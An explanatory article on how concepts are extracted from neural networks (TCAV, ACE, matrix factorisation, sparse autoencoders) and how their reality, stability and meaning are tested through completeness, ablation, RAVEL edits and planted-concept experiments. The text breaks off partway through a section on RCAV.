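# Testing concept-based explanations: whether the concepts found in a neural network are real, stable and meaningful to people

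## How concepts are extracted from a neural network

Concept discovery is a family of methods from interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A discovery method searches the numbers a trained network computes internally for patterns that recur across many inputs. It presents each pattern as a concept, such as "wheel" or "striped" in a network that classifies photographs, or "legal language" in one that predicts text. Researchers don't specify which concepts to look for, and they usually have no list of right answers to check the output against, so they have had to devise separate tests of whether a discovered concept is real, stable and meaningful to people.

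A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using weights the network learned in training, and passes on a new list. The list a layer computes for a given input to the network is called that input's activation at that layer. An activation with 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and inputs the network treats alike tend to have activations that lie close together.

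A single neuron, meaning one number in the list, is a poor unit to inspect because it can respond to several unrelated things. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a research summary from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore look for directions in activation space, which are fixed mixtures of many neurons. A direction that stands for a concept is called a concept vector.

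### Concepts that a person picks

Early concept vectors came from labelled examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV). To get a CAV for "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer. A linear classifier then finds a flat boundary between the striped activations and the random ones. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side. Thirty images per concept were enough in one of the paper's experiments.

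A direction for stripes does not yet tell anyone whether stripes matter to the output "zebra". For that, Kim and colleagues proposed Testing with CAVs (TCAV). Write f(x) for the activation of a zebra photograph x, h for the rest of the network, which turns that activation into a zebra score, and v for the CAV. If the activation moves a tiny step along v, the score changes at the rate

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

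The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which this rate is positive:

TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

If a step toward "striped" raises the zebra score in 90 photographs out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.9. Only the sign of S(x) counts, so a network whose zebra score rises only slightly in those 90 photographs gets the same TCAV score as one whose zebra score rises sharply.

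A linear classifier can find a boundary between almost any two sets of images, including two random ones, so it produces a CAV whether or not the examples share anything. Kim and colleagues guard against this by training the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random batches, and keeping the concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test.

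The t-test does not help with correlated concepts. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, imagine a classifier that uses only an animal's colour, in a dataset where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The vector for "cat" may then lie close to the vector for colour, giving "cat" a high TCAV score. TCAV measures association, so a high score does not establish that the concept caused the prediction.

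### ACE, the founding discovery method

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) objected that the number of possible concepts is unlimited, that each one needs a set of hand-labelled examples, and that people may pick the wrong ones. In their own results for the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Of the 50 training images they checked, 48 contained a jersey. An analyst choosing concepts by hand would have started with the ball and might never have tested jerseys.

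Their method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), removes the analyst from the choice. Ghorbani and colleagues concede that a precise definition of "concept" is hard to give, and set three requirements in its place:

- Meaningfulness: an example of the concept means something on its own, as a patch of striped skin does and a single pixel does not, and different people attach similar meanings to it.
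- Coherency: the examples look alike, and look different from the examples of other concepts.
- Importance: the concept's presence is necessary for the network to predict the class correctly.

ACE takes a trained classifier and a few dozen images of one class, and proceeds in five steps.

1. It cuts every image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, at three resolutions. The coarse cut tends to yield whole objects, the middle one parts of objects, and the fine one textures and colours.
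2. It resizes each segment to the network's input size, feeds it in as though it were a photograph, and records the activation at a late layer.
3. It groups the activations with k-means. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle. Each cluster is a candidate concept.
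4. It discards the segments far from their cluster's centre, and whole clusters that come from only one or a few images, such as the grass under a single police van.
5. It computes a TCAV score for each surviving cluster, with the cluster's segments as the concept examples, and ranks the clusters by that score.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied this method to 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used 25 clusters per class before filtering and had 30 people judge samples of the output.

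Segmentation and clustering automate work that a patient person could do better, namely cutting out meaningful pieces and sorting them. Clustering is the more error-prone step because it measures similarity by distance in the network's activation space. Segments that are close together in that space may not look alike to people, which Ghorbani and colleagues offer as one possible reason why some clusters were incoherent. They also found that wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces formed three clusters with similarly high TCAV scores. It remained open whether the network represents three separate concepts or the algorithm had split one.

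The importance requirement and its measure also match only loosely. The requirement is that a concept be necessary for a correct prediction, but the TCAV score measures how often a tiny step toward the concept raises the class score. A concept can easily score high even if the network would still recognise the object without it, so Ghorbani and colleagues also checked importance by removing concepts from images and measuring the accuracy.

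### One formula behind the methods

Later methods replaced k-means with other algorithms, and for some years they looked like separate inventions. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that they all solve one problem, known in signal processing as dictionary learning. Stack the activations of n inputs as the rows of a matrix A, with p numbers in each row. The method looks for k concept vectors, which form the columns of a matrix V, and for a matrix U of coefficients, such that

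A ≈ UVᵀ

with the sum of squared differences between the two sides as small as possible. For a single input with activation a, this reads a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ: so much of the first concept, so much of the second, and so on. V is the dictionary, the full set of concept vectors that one run returns.

A good fit to A does not determine the concepts. For any solution and any invertible k × k matrix R, replacing U with UR and V with V(R⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product UVᵀ unchanged but can change every concept vector. The constraint that a method puts on U and V singles out one dictionary, and the methods differ in this constraint.

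| Method | Constraint | How it describes one activation |
|---|---|---|
| k-means (as in ACE) | Each row of U has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 | As the centre of one cluster |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | VᵀV = I: the concept vectors have length 1 and stand at right angles | As a mixture of all concepts, in positive and negative amounts |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0 | As a sum of parts, with nothing subtracted |
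| Sparse autoencoder | A small neural network computes U from A, and few entries in each row are non-zero | As a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary |

k-means has to assign an image crop showing a wheel and a car door to a single concept, which could be "wheel", "door" or "wheel with door". PCA allows mixtures and has the lowest reconstruction error that any k vectors can reach. But it finds directions in which the activations vary, so it may miss a dog's head that appears in every picture of the class "dog". It also allows negative amounts of a concept, which can produce activations that the network would never compute. NMF allows mixtures but not negative amounts, and the methods ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanation) and CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) use it partly for this reason. In the last layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, Fel and colleagues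 measured a relative reconstruction error of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. They preferred NMF because its error is only slightly higher than PCA's and its concepts are easier to interpret.

### Sparse autoencoders

Most work on language models uses the last row of the table. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. For an activation x, in the form set out in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), it computes

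f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first line, the encoder, turns the activation into a long list f(x) with one number for each dictionary entry. The second line, the decoder, adds the corresponding vectors back together into x̂, an approximation of x. Each entry is a latent, and column i of W_dec is the concept vector of latent i. So f(x) plays the part of a row of U, and W_dec the part of V, apart from the constant b_dec. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

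L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖W_dec,i‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. The penalty must include the length of the decoder column, ‖W_dec,i‖, unless that length is controlled in some other way. Otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening the columns to match.

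This penalty is known to make latent values too small, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) illustrates with a single latent, f. Suppose the value to reconstruct is 1, the decoder column has length 1, and λ = 1. The loss is then (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = ½. The autoencoder therefore outputs half the correct value, even though f = 1 would reconstruct it perfectly. Newer variants avoid the penalty. TopK autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the largest latents for each input, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold below which a latent is set to zero.

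The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), one of the founding works, split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 latents. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most, or push the model's activation along the latent's decoder direction and see how the output changes. A person or another language model then writes a label. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders on image models. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained them on four large vision models and got better reconstructions than with classical dictionary learning at the same sparsity.

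The objective L measures only reconstruction and sparsity. It doesn't measure whether a latent is meaningful or how the later layers use x, so these and any other properties people hope for in a latent can arise only as by-products of training.

### The separate claims behind one concept

A method that returns a cluster and a researcher who writes "wheel" beside it have together made several claims at once. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, distinguish between recovering a structure, describing it, showing that the model computes with it and putting it to use, and point out that success at one does not imply success at another. For a discovered concept the claims come to five:

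1. The pattern is in the activations. The network's activations really do have this structure, and the method did not create it.
2. The network uses it. The output depends on the pattern.
3. Another run would find it, with a different random seed, a different sample of data or slightly different settings.
4. People recognise it. Different people see the same thing in its examples.
5. The label is right. The word predicts where the concept is active and where it is not.

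When Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on the class "police van", the tyre was among the four most important concepts.

A pattern can be present in a network's activations without affecting its prediction. Asphalt appears in almost every police van photograph, and Ghorbani and colleagues expected it to form a coherent cluster, but they report that it was not important for the prediction. Similarly, a classifier that relied only on the word "Police" on the side of the van could still have a coherent cluster of wheels. Fel and colleagues make the same point with grass, which may help to reconstruct the activations of St Bernard photographs without helping the network to recognise the dog.

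Alternatively, the network may depend on wheels, but the cluster may be an accident of one k-means run. With different starting centres, k-means might separate rims from tyres, or group wheels with round headlamps. The network is the same in every run, and each of these clusters could get a high TCAV score, much as the three oceans did.

Suppose every run returns the same cluster of image segments, showing wheels, wheel arches and the dark strip under the bumper. The cluster is stable, and the network may well use it, but people shown the segments would struggle to say what they have in common.

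People may also agree, correctly, that the segments show wheels even if the activations of whole photographs contain no wheel direction. ACE pads each cut-out segment with plain grey before passing it to the network, so the cluster may have formed because the network responds to a disc on a blank background, which never appears in an ordinary photograph.

The label can be wrong even when everything else about the concept is right. All the segments come from photographs of police vans, so every wheel among them is a road wheel with a black tyre, and most touch asphalt. The labels "wheel" and "black tyre on a road" both fit these examples. Choosing between them requires images from outside the class, such as a bicycle wheel or a spare tyre hanging on a garage wall.

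## Whether the concept is in the network and whether the network uses it

Researchers who call a discovered concept "real" may mean any of three things:

- The concept is decodable. A simple classifier that sees only the activations can tell, better than chance, whether the concept is present in the input.
- The network uses it. Changing the pattern inside the network changes the output in the way the concept would lead one to expect.
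- It is a natural unit of the computation. The later layers treat the pattern as one thing, so that it can vary while other concepts stay fixed, and a description that splits it or blends it with a neighbour fits the computation less well.

A classifier can decode a property from a network's activations even when the property doesn't help the network with its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed this by training language models on a task for which a given linguistic property was no help. A classifier could still decode the property with better than baseline accuracy. This held even when training started from random word vectors, so the property cannot have come from vectors learned elsewhere. A network can evidently encode a property just because the input contains it.

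Conversely, a network can rely on a pattern that people have no word for. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, imagines a classifier that distinguishes sweaters from shoes by a fine texture typical of sweaters, which people never use to tell them apart. He takes adversarial examples as evidence that networks do rely on such patterns. For example, noise too faint for people to see can change a classifier's label for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon". Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, leaves open whether such examples reveal useful patterns or just a failure to represent anything.

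If the classifier uses the sweater texture, the texture is as real a part of the computation as a wheel would be, but it isn't a human concept. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it effectively. By this definition, "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and a researcher who learned to describe the texture to colleagues would make it a human concept without changing the network.

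### What it takes to represent a human concept

Freiesleben's own definition combines the first two senses. A part of a model represents a concept if that part is active for instances of the concept and removing or manipulating it eliminates or changes the concept's role in the prediction. For example, a part that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and removing it would make the network fail at sums it could do before.

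Freiesleben applies this definition to network dissection, a method that compares single channels of an image classifier with regions that people have labelled. The method measures overlap by dividing the area that the active region and the labelled region share by the area they cover together. It counts an overlap of 4% as a match, and the best examples shown reach only about 30%. Removing units lowered accuracy on the affected classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that single units probably do not represent human concepts.

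That conclusion does not extend to directions that span many units, which is what most discovery methods return. The small effect of removing units is also ambiguous. In one network, as many as 37 units matched "airplane", so the remaining units may make up for the ones removed. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 would make little difference too, but did not measure this.

Räz proposes a stricter standard, based on the distinction between a concept's extension, the set of things it applies to, and its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. For example, a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs. Discovery methods present a concept as a set of examples, and several meanings can fit the same set. Where people see an airplane, a network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. That response could satisfy both of Freiesleben's conditions by being active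 for every airplane photograph and necessary for recognising hangars. This evidence would show that the network responds to the things people call airplanes and uses that response, but not that it has learned the concept "airplane".

### Taking concepts out and putting them back

The most direct way to test whether a network uses a concept is to remove the concept and see how the network's output changes. For ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues adapted two measures from earlier work on pixels. The smallest sufficient set is the smallest set of concepts that is enough for the network to predict the class. The smallest destroying set is the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong.

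They took 1,000 validation images from their 100 ImageNet classes, cut each into segments and assigned every segment to the ACE concept it most resembled. They then added or removed concepts, starting with the most important. The top five concepts alone brought accuracy to within 80% of the original. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

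This addresses the importance requirement far more directly than a TCAV score does, but the sets are not necessarily the smallest. Twenty-five concepts can form more than 33 million sets, and Ghorbani and colleagues tested only those given by a single ordering, which might place two near-duplicates at the top. Five concepts may also cover most of the object. If a network fails to recognise a police van without its wheels, windows, doors and lettering, that does not show that the network depends on any one of them.

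In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues later accounted for the size of the removed area by plotting accuracy against the share of pixels hidden, using 500 images from ten classes. When they started from a fully hidden image and revealed concepts in order of importance, ACE's order did hardly better than a random one. They used a different classifier from Ghorbani and colleagues, so the two results do not strictly conflict, but ACE's ranking looks less dependable than the 2019 figures suggest.

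Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the network could recognize a class from its concepts without their usual arrangement. For each class, they made 100 images by scattering examples of its four most important concepts at random over a blank background. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would get 0.1% right. The network recognized zebras from scattered patches of zebra skin. It therefore uses the patches, and for these classes it barely needs the object's shape.

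#### Insertion and deletion scores

Newer work condenses such curves into two scores, concept deletion and concept insertion. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) computes both by editing the activation rather than the image. It removes a concept by setting the concept's coefficients in U to zero, where A ≈ UVᵀ. For the deletion score, it removes concepts in order of importance and measures the area above the accuracy curve, so the score is high if accuracy collapses early. For the insertion score, it starts from a blank representation and puts the concepts back, so the score is high if accuracy recovers early.

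The FACE paper compares its method with ICE and CRAFT, using 25 concepts per class. The scores below are for ResNet-34, an image classifier, on ImageNet, COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces).

| Method | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | COCO insertion | COCO deletion | CelebA insertion | CelebA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.883 | 0.632 | 0.910 | 0.365 |
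| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.861 | 0.691 | 0.953 | 0.604 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.971 | 0.894 | 0.971 | 0.635 |

The two scores can differ because concepts can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary for it. On CelebA, a few of FACE's concepts restore nearly all the accuracy, yet removing concepts lowers accuracy much less than on ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that a few features are enough to choose between the CelebA classifier's four classes, while removing them need not change the prediction. A network would behave the same way if it had two cues and either one was enough for the prediction.

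FACE adds a penalty to non-negative matrix factorisation. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the network's predictions shift when an activation reconstructed from the concepts replaces the original. Bhusal and colleagues added it because even a small reconstruction error can change the prediction if it lies in a direction that the last layer amplifies. On ImageNet, ICE had the lowest reconstruction error (0.296, against 0.497 for FACE) but the highest divergence (0.359, against 0.220). With CRAFT's reconstructions, the network correctly classified only 40% of a set of "train" images, all of which it had originally classified correctly.

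Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to whether a dictionary has kept what the network uses. FACE's lead in the table is partly to be expected, because its training objective rewards preserving predictions and both scores measure predictions. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether this objective made the concepts harder for people to understand.

### Completeness

Insertion and deletion curves depend on how one ranks the concepts. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposed a score that needs no ranking. It measures how much of the network's accuracy remains when one keeps the concept scores and discards the rest of the activation.

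1. For each part of the input, such as a patch of an image, take the inner product of its activation with every concept vector. Set values below a threshold to zero, since they show only that the concept is absent, and rescale the rest.
2. Train a decoder g that turns these concept scores back into a full activation.
3. Pass that activation through the remaining layers h, with their weights unchanged, and count how often the output matches the correct label.

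The completeness score is

η = (A_concepts − a_r) / (A_model − a_r)

where A_concepts is the best accuracy that any decoder g can reach, A_model is the accuracy of the intact network, and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose the network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time, and the concepts alone give 74%. Then η = (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80, so the concepts keep four fifths of the network's advantage over guessing.

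Completeness is measured for a set of concepts, so it can detect concepts that matter only in combination. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that computes XOR. The network takes two yes/no features, each equally likely to be on or off, and outputs "yes" when exactly one of them is on. Knowing one feature doesn't help predict the output, so each feature alone has η = 0, while the pair has η = 1. TCAV would miss both features, because raising one raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the other half, which gives a score of 0.5, the same as a random direction. Yeh and colleagues divide the credit using Shapley values, which average what a concept adds over all possible orders of adding the concepts. Here each feature adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so each gets one half.

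#### A complete set can consist of concepts the network ignores

The calculation never alters what the network does with an ordinary input. It shows that someone could predict the right label from the concepts, but not that the network uses them.

The colour-only classifier that Yeh and colleagues imagined in 2022 makes the gap plain. With as many cats as dogs, calling white animals cats and black ones dogs is right 90% of the time. Suppose that species is perfectly decodable from an intermediate layer, although the later layers ignore it. A decoder that receives only the species score can output the activation of a typical white animal for every cat and of a typical black one for every dog. The later layers then label every animal correctly, and

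η = (1.00 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 1.25

Species, the concept that the network ignores, scores higher than colour, which scores exactly 1. If the comparison used the network's own outputs instead of the correct labels, the score for species would fall to 0.80, which still looks fairly high.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a formula for the simplest case that leads to the same conclusion. For one concept c and one output h(x), each taking the values +1 and −1, the main term of the score is

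½ + ½ Σ_ℓ |E[h(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| · Pr(c(x) = ℓ)

If stripes appear in 30% of the images, and the network outputs "zebra" for 90% of those and 5% of the rest, the two conditional averages are 0.8 and −0.9. The term then equals ½ + ½(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.935. The formula uses only these frequencies, so savannah grass would get the same figure if its frequencies were the same.

#### A flexible decoder

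Some of the score may also come from the decoder, g, rather than from the concepts. Yeh and colleagues used a small neural network with 500 hidden units for g. They point out that g's output has to pass through the later layers of the network under study, which ties the score to that network. This constraint is weak near the end of a network, where g only needs to learn one typical activation per class and choose between them.

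*CEBaB* (2022) reports completeness above 0.9 for every language model tested, using only four concepts from restaurant reviews (food, service, ambiance and noise) and a decoder of the same size. Those four aspects may determine how positive a review is, or the decoder could be picking up other information from the exact values of the four continuous scores. The completeness figure does not distinguish between these explanations, but a comparison with random concept vectors would help.

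Such leakage happens in concept bottleneck models, which are networks designed to make every prediction through a layer of named concepts. In the experiments of *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), removing some of the concepts barely changed accuracy on the main task when training put little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, because the remaining concept values had taken on the missing information. When training put heavy weight on the concepts, removing some of them lowered accuracy.

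However, a network with leakage may still use the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports a test on bird photographs in which researchers corrected concept values by hand and checked whether the predictions improved. With a full set of 112 concepts, predictions improved for every leaky model, though only minimally for one type. With an incomplete set, several models stopped responding to corrections.

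One can avoid the trained decoder. Yeh and colleagues allow g to be a linear map. Grobrügge and colleagues define completeness differently, by splitting the weights of the final classification layer among the concepts and a remainder. The contributions add up exactly to the class score, and the remainder's contribution is the part the concepts miss. Because the network itself applies these weights, the result is closer to a measure of the network's use of the concepts. The method works only if every operation after the chosen layer is linear.

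### Small steps and ablation

The tests so far grade a whole dictionary or a ranking. To grade one concept at a time, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, treat each concept as a function a(h) that turns an activation h into a single number, positive when the concept is active. They define two edits. Small-step addition moves h a tiny distance ε in the direction that raises a(h) most. Ablation moves h the shortest distance that brings the concept's value to zero. When the concept is linear, a(h) = vᵀh, both have a closed form:

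addition: h′ = h + εv (with v scaled to length 1)

ablation: h′ = h − (vᵀh / vᵀv) v

Ablation subtracts the part of h that lies along v. For h = (3, 1) and v = (1, 1), vᵀh is 4 and vᵀv is 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1), and vᵀh′ is 0 as required.

Li and colleagues then measure how much the output changed, using the training loss, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs, or the raw score of either the predicted or the correct class. Taking a small step and measuring the predicted class's score gives the slope that TCAV computes, but Li and colleagues use its size as well as its sign.

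The two edits can give different results for the same concept. Suppose wheels raise the "police van" score until a(h) reaches 1 and add nothing after that. If a photograph has a(h) = 5, a small step has no effect, but ablation removes everything the wheels contributed. If a(h) is already 0, ablation changes nothing, but a small step may raise the score. A researcher who claims that the network used wheels to classify a particular photograph therefore needs the ablation result, because the slope measures only the effect of slightly increasing a(h).

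### RAVEL and targeted edits

An ablation can change the output by damaging the activation in general. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, therefore test whether an edit changes one attribute of an entity and leaves the others unchanged. RAVEL is a benchmark for language models that covers five types of entity, such as cities and Nobel laureates, each with several attributes. For example, it includes the country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude of 3,552 cities.

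Suppose a method has found a direction or subspace F that supposedly holds a city's continent. The researchers run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the value of F. They then run it on "Paris is in the continent of" and overwrite F with the Tokyo value. If F holds the continent, the model should now output "Asia". They make the same edit while the model completes "People in Paris speak", and here the answer should remain "French". Two scores record the results:

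Cause = the fraction of edits after which the target attribute changes to the other entity's value

Iso = the fraction of edits after which the other attributes keep their own values, averaged over those attributes

The Disentangle score is the average of the Cause and Iso scores. A score of one half means little, because an edit that replaces everything about Paris with everything about Tokyo gets Cause = 1 and Iso = 0, and an edit that does nothing gets the reverse. To score well above one half, a method has to find something that the model uses and represents separately from related attributes. RAVEL is therefore the closest of these tests to a measure of natural units.

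Huang and colleagues ran several methods on the language model Llama2-7B and tested each on cities or prompts held out from training. Their own method, Multi-task Distributed Alignment Search, was the most effective. It uses labelled examples to search for a subspace whose replacement produces the right answers. Its success suggests that partly separate subspaces exist in the model, but it does not show that an unsupervised discovery method would find them. Sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis return directions without names, so Huang and colleagues had to train a classifier to pick the directions that belong to each attribute. A low score for these methods could therefore come from the classifier's choices. The autoencoder also reconstructs activations imperfectly, which adds error to every edit.

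A low score may even be accurate. Being in Japan entails being in Asia, so a model might not store country and continent separately, and Huang and colleagues accept that some pairs of attributes may be inseparable. The attributes also come from people, so RAVEL cannot test a concept like the sweater texture, for which nobody can write down the expected answer.

### Edits that produce unnatural activations

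Every test that edits an activation relies on the result resembling something the network might compute by itself. If it doesn't, the output may show how the network handles activations it would not normally produce. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues take values of F from real inputs. However, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that inserting a value from one real input into the activation from another can still produce an unrealistic combination.

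Combining coordinates from the activations of two real inputs can produce an activation outside the region their class occupies. Suppose that region is a disc of radius r, and two inputs have activations at (r, 0) and (0, r) relative to its centre. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also measured three common kinds of edit in practice, including reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

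Such a shift is harmless if it has no effect on the later layers. For example, adding v to an activation h does not change the output of a weight matrix W if Wv = 0, since W(h + v) = Wh. Shifts are dangerous when they activate pathways that no ordinary input would. Makelov and colleagues (2023), cited by Grant and colleagues, showed that an edit of this kind can appear to confirm a false hypothesis. For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, n and d. The first, n, is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but the later layers do not use it. The second, d, is 0 for every real input, and the network's output equals d. The network therefore does not use the concept, and its output is 0 for every real input.

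Now a researcher proposes v = (1, 1) as the concept vector. The projection onto v tracks the concept because of n. The researcher takes an input without the concept, (−1, 0), and replaces its component along v with that of an input with the concept, (1, 0). This gives (0, 1), and the output rises to 1. The opposite swap gives (0, −1) and an output of −1. The edit controls the output perfectly and in the expected direction, but it does so through the second coordinate, which never varies in normal operation.

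According to Grant and colleagues, whether a shift in activations does harm depends on the claim being made. A shift that leaves the final output unchanged cannot mislead anyone about the output, but it may mislead them about the layers in between. They also tested an extra training penalty that keeps edited activations near natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, it reduced the shift without loss of accuracy. Because the penalty adjusts a subspace while the researcher is still searching for it, it does not directly help with ablating a concept vector that a discovery method has already fixed. In that case, the best a researcher can do is check how far the edited activations have moved.

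Tests that hide parts of an image have the same problem as ACE's grey-padded segments. Grobrügge and colleagues pass the mask through the network along with the image, so that the layers discard values that come only from hidden areas. They report that this doesn't fully solve the problem at the edges, where a mask's outline can reveal the shape of what it hides.

### Whether an effect identifies the right unit

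Even an edit that stays within the natural range may not settle which vectors to treat as individual concepts. Suppose a dictionary contains vectors for "wheel" and "door", and we replace them with their sum and their difference. Removing both new vectors removes the same information as removing both old ones. Completeness is also unchanged if we leave out the thresholding step, because a decoder can recover the old scores from the new ones by arithmetic. A small step along "wheel plus door" will probably raise the "police van" score too. Tests on whole sets therefore cannot distinguish the two dictionaries, and a test on a single concept can do so only if it also checks, as RAVEL does, that nothing else has changed.

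Real methods disagree in this way. For rabbit photographs, CRAFT's most important concept is the head, while FACE's is the fur on the body. Bhusal and colleagues take FACE's higher scores as a sign that its concepts are closer to the network's reasoning. But averaged over ten classes, the insertion scores are 0.93 for CRAFT and 0.97 for FACE, so a few concepts from either dictionary are enough to restore most of the accuracy. The wider gap in deletion, 0.75 against 0.89, favours FACE's dictionary as a whole, but it does not establish that the network recognises a rabbit by its fur rather than by its head or some mixture of the two.

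One reply is that many users don't need the right unit. Someone who wants to know which changes to a photograph would alter the output can use either dictionary, as long as its predictions are correct. The unit matters for stronger claims, such as that the network contains a wheel detector or that deleting one concept will remove only one behaviour.

For claims of that kind, Räz recommends robustness analysis, in which a concept becomes more credible when several methods with different weaknesses find it independently. He suggests combining TCAV with feature visualisation, which constructs an image that activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. Discovery methods are less independent of one another because they all solve the same reconstruction problem, so an error that comes from this shared approach could affect all of them.

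## Tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers test discovery methods on cases where they already know what there is to find, which can reveal errors that all the methods share. Some plant concepts in artificial data and count how many a method recovers. Others replace something learned in training, such as the network's weights or the method's own concept vectors, with random numbers. If a score stays just as high after the replacement, a high score is not evidence that the method found something learned.

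### Shapes planted in images

In the 2019 paper that introduced the completeness score, Yeh and colleagues also ran a test with planted concepts. They drew images using 15 different shapes, each of which appeared with probability one half, in random colours and positions. A network had to predict 15 yes/no labels that depended on only five of the shapes, and the other ten were distractors. For example, one label was "yes" whenever shape 3 was present, and another was "yes" when exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present.

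Five discovery methods each returned five concept vectors. Twenty graduate students each judged two methods, so every method had eight judges. For each vector, a student saw the ten image pieces closest to it and picked the shape that these pieces most clearly had in common. A relevant shape counted only once, even if a student picked it for several vectors.

| Method | Relevant shapes found, out of 5 | Answers that matched the most common answer, out of 5 |
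|---|---|---|
| ACE on image segments | 2.75 | 4.75 |
| ACE on image patches | 3.00 | 4.63 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| PCA | 3.88 | 4.38 |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Every method did better than guessing, which would find about 1.5 relevant shapes. But with ACE on segments, participants agreed on almost every answer and still found barely half of the relevant shapes. Yeh and colleagues attribute the methods' failures to returning the same shape twice, a vector whose examples all contained two shapes, or a distractor. People can easily agree on a duplicate or a distractor, so their agreement does not show that a set of concepts is correct.

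The test favours Yeh and colleagues' own method, which performed best, because they train its concept vectors to preserve the network's predictions, and the correct labels depend only on the five relevant shapes. PCA and k-means only summarise activations. If the network also encoded the distractors, as networks often do with properties irrelevant to their task, a distractor among the k-means concepts may describe the activations correctly. Yeh and colleagues knew which shapes determined the labels, but not how the trained network represented them. They also set each method to find exactly five concepts, but nobody knows the right number for a real network.

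### A planted effect on the predictions

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, planted a concept whose effect on each prediction they could measure. They raised the contrast of only the cancerous tissue in microscope images of lymph nodes, so a classifier trained on these images could use contrast as a cue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3%, which people can hardly see, and recorded how much the prediction changed. This gave the classifier's actual sensitivity to contrast for each image.

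They used these measurements to check the slope S(x) from TCAV against a method of their own, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV). RCAV moves the activation a full step of length α along the concept vector and recomputes the output:

s(x) = h(f(x) + αv) − h(f(x)), with v scaled to length 1

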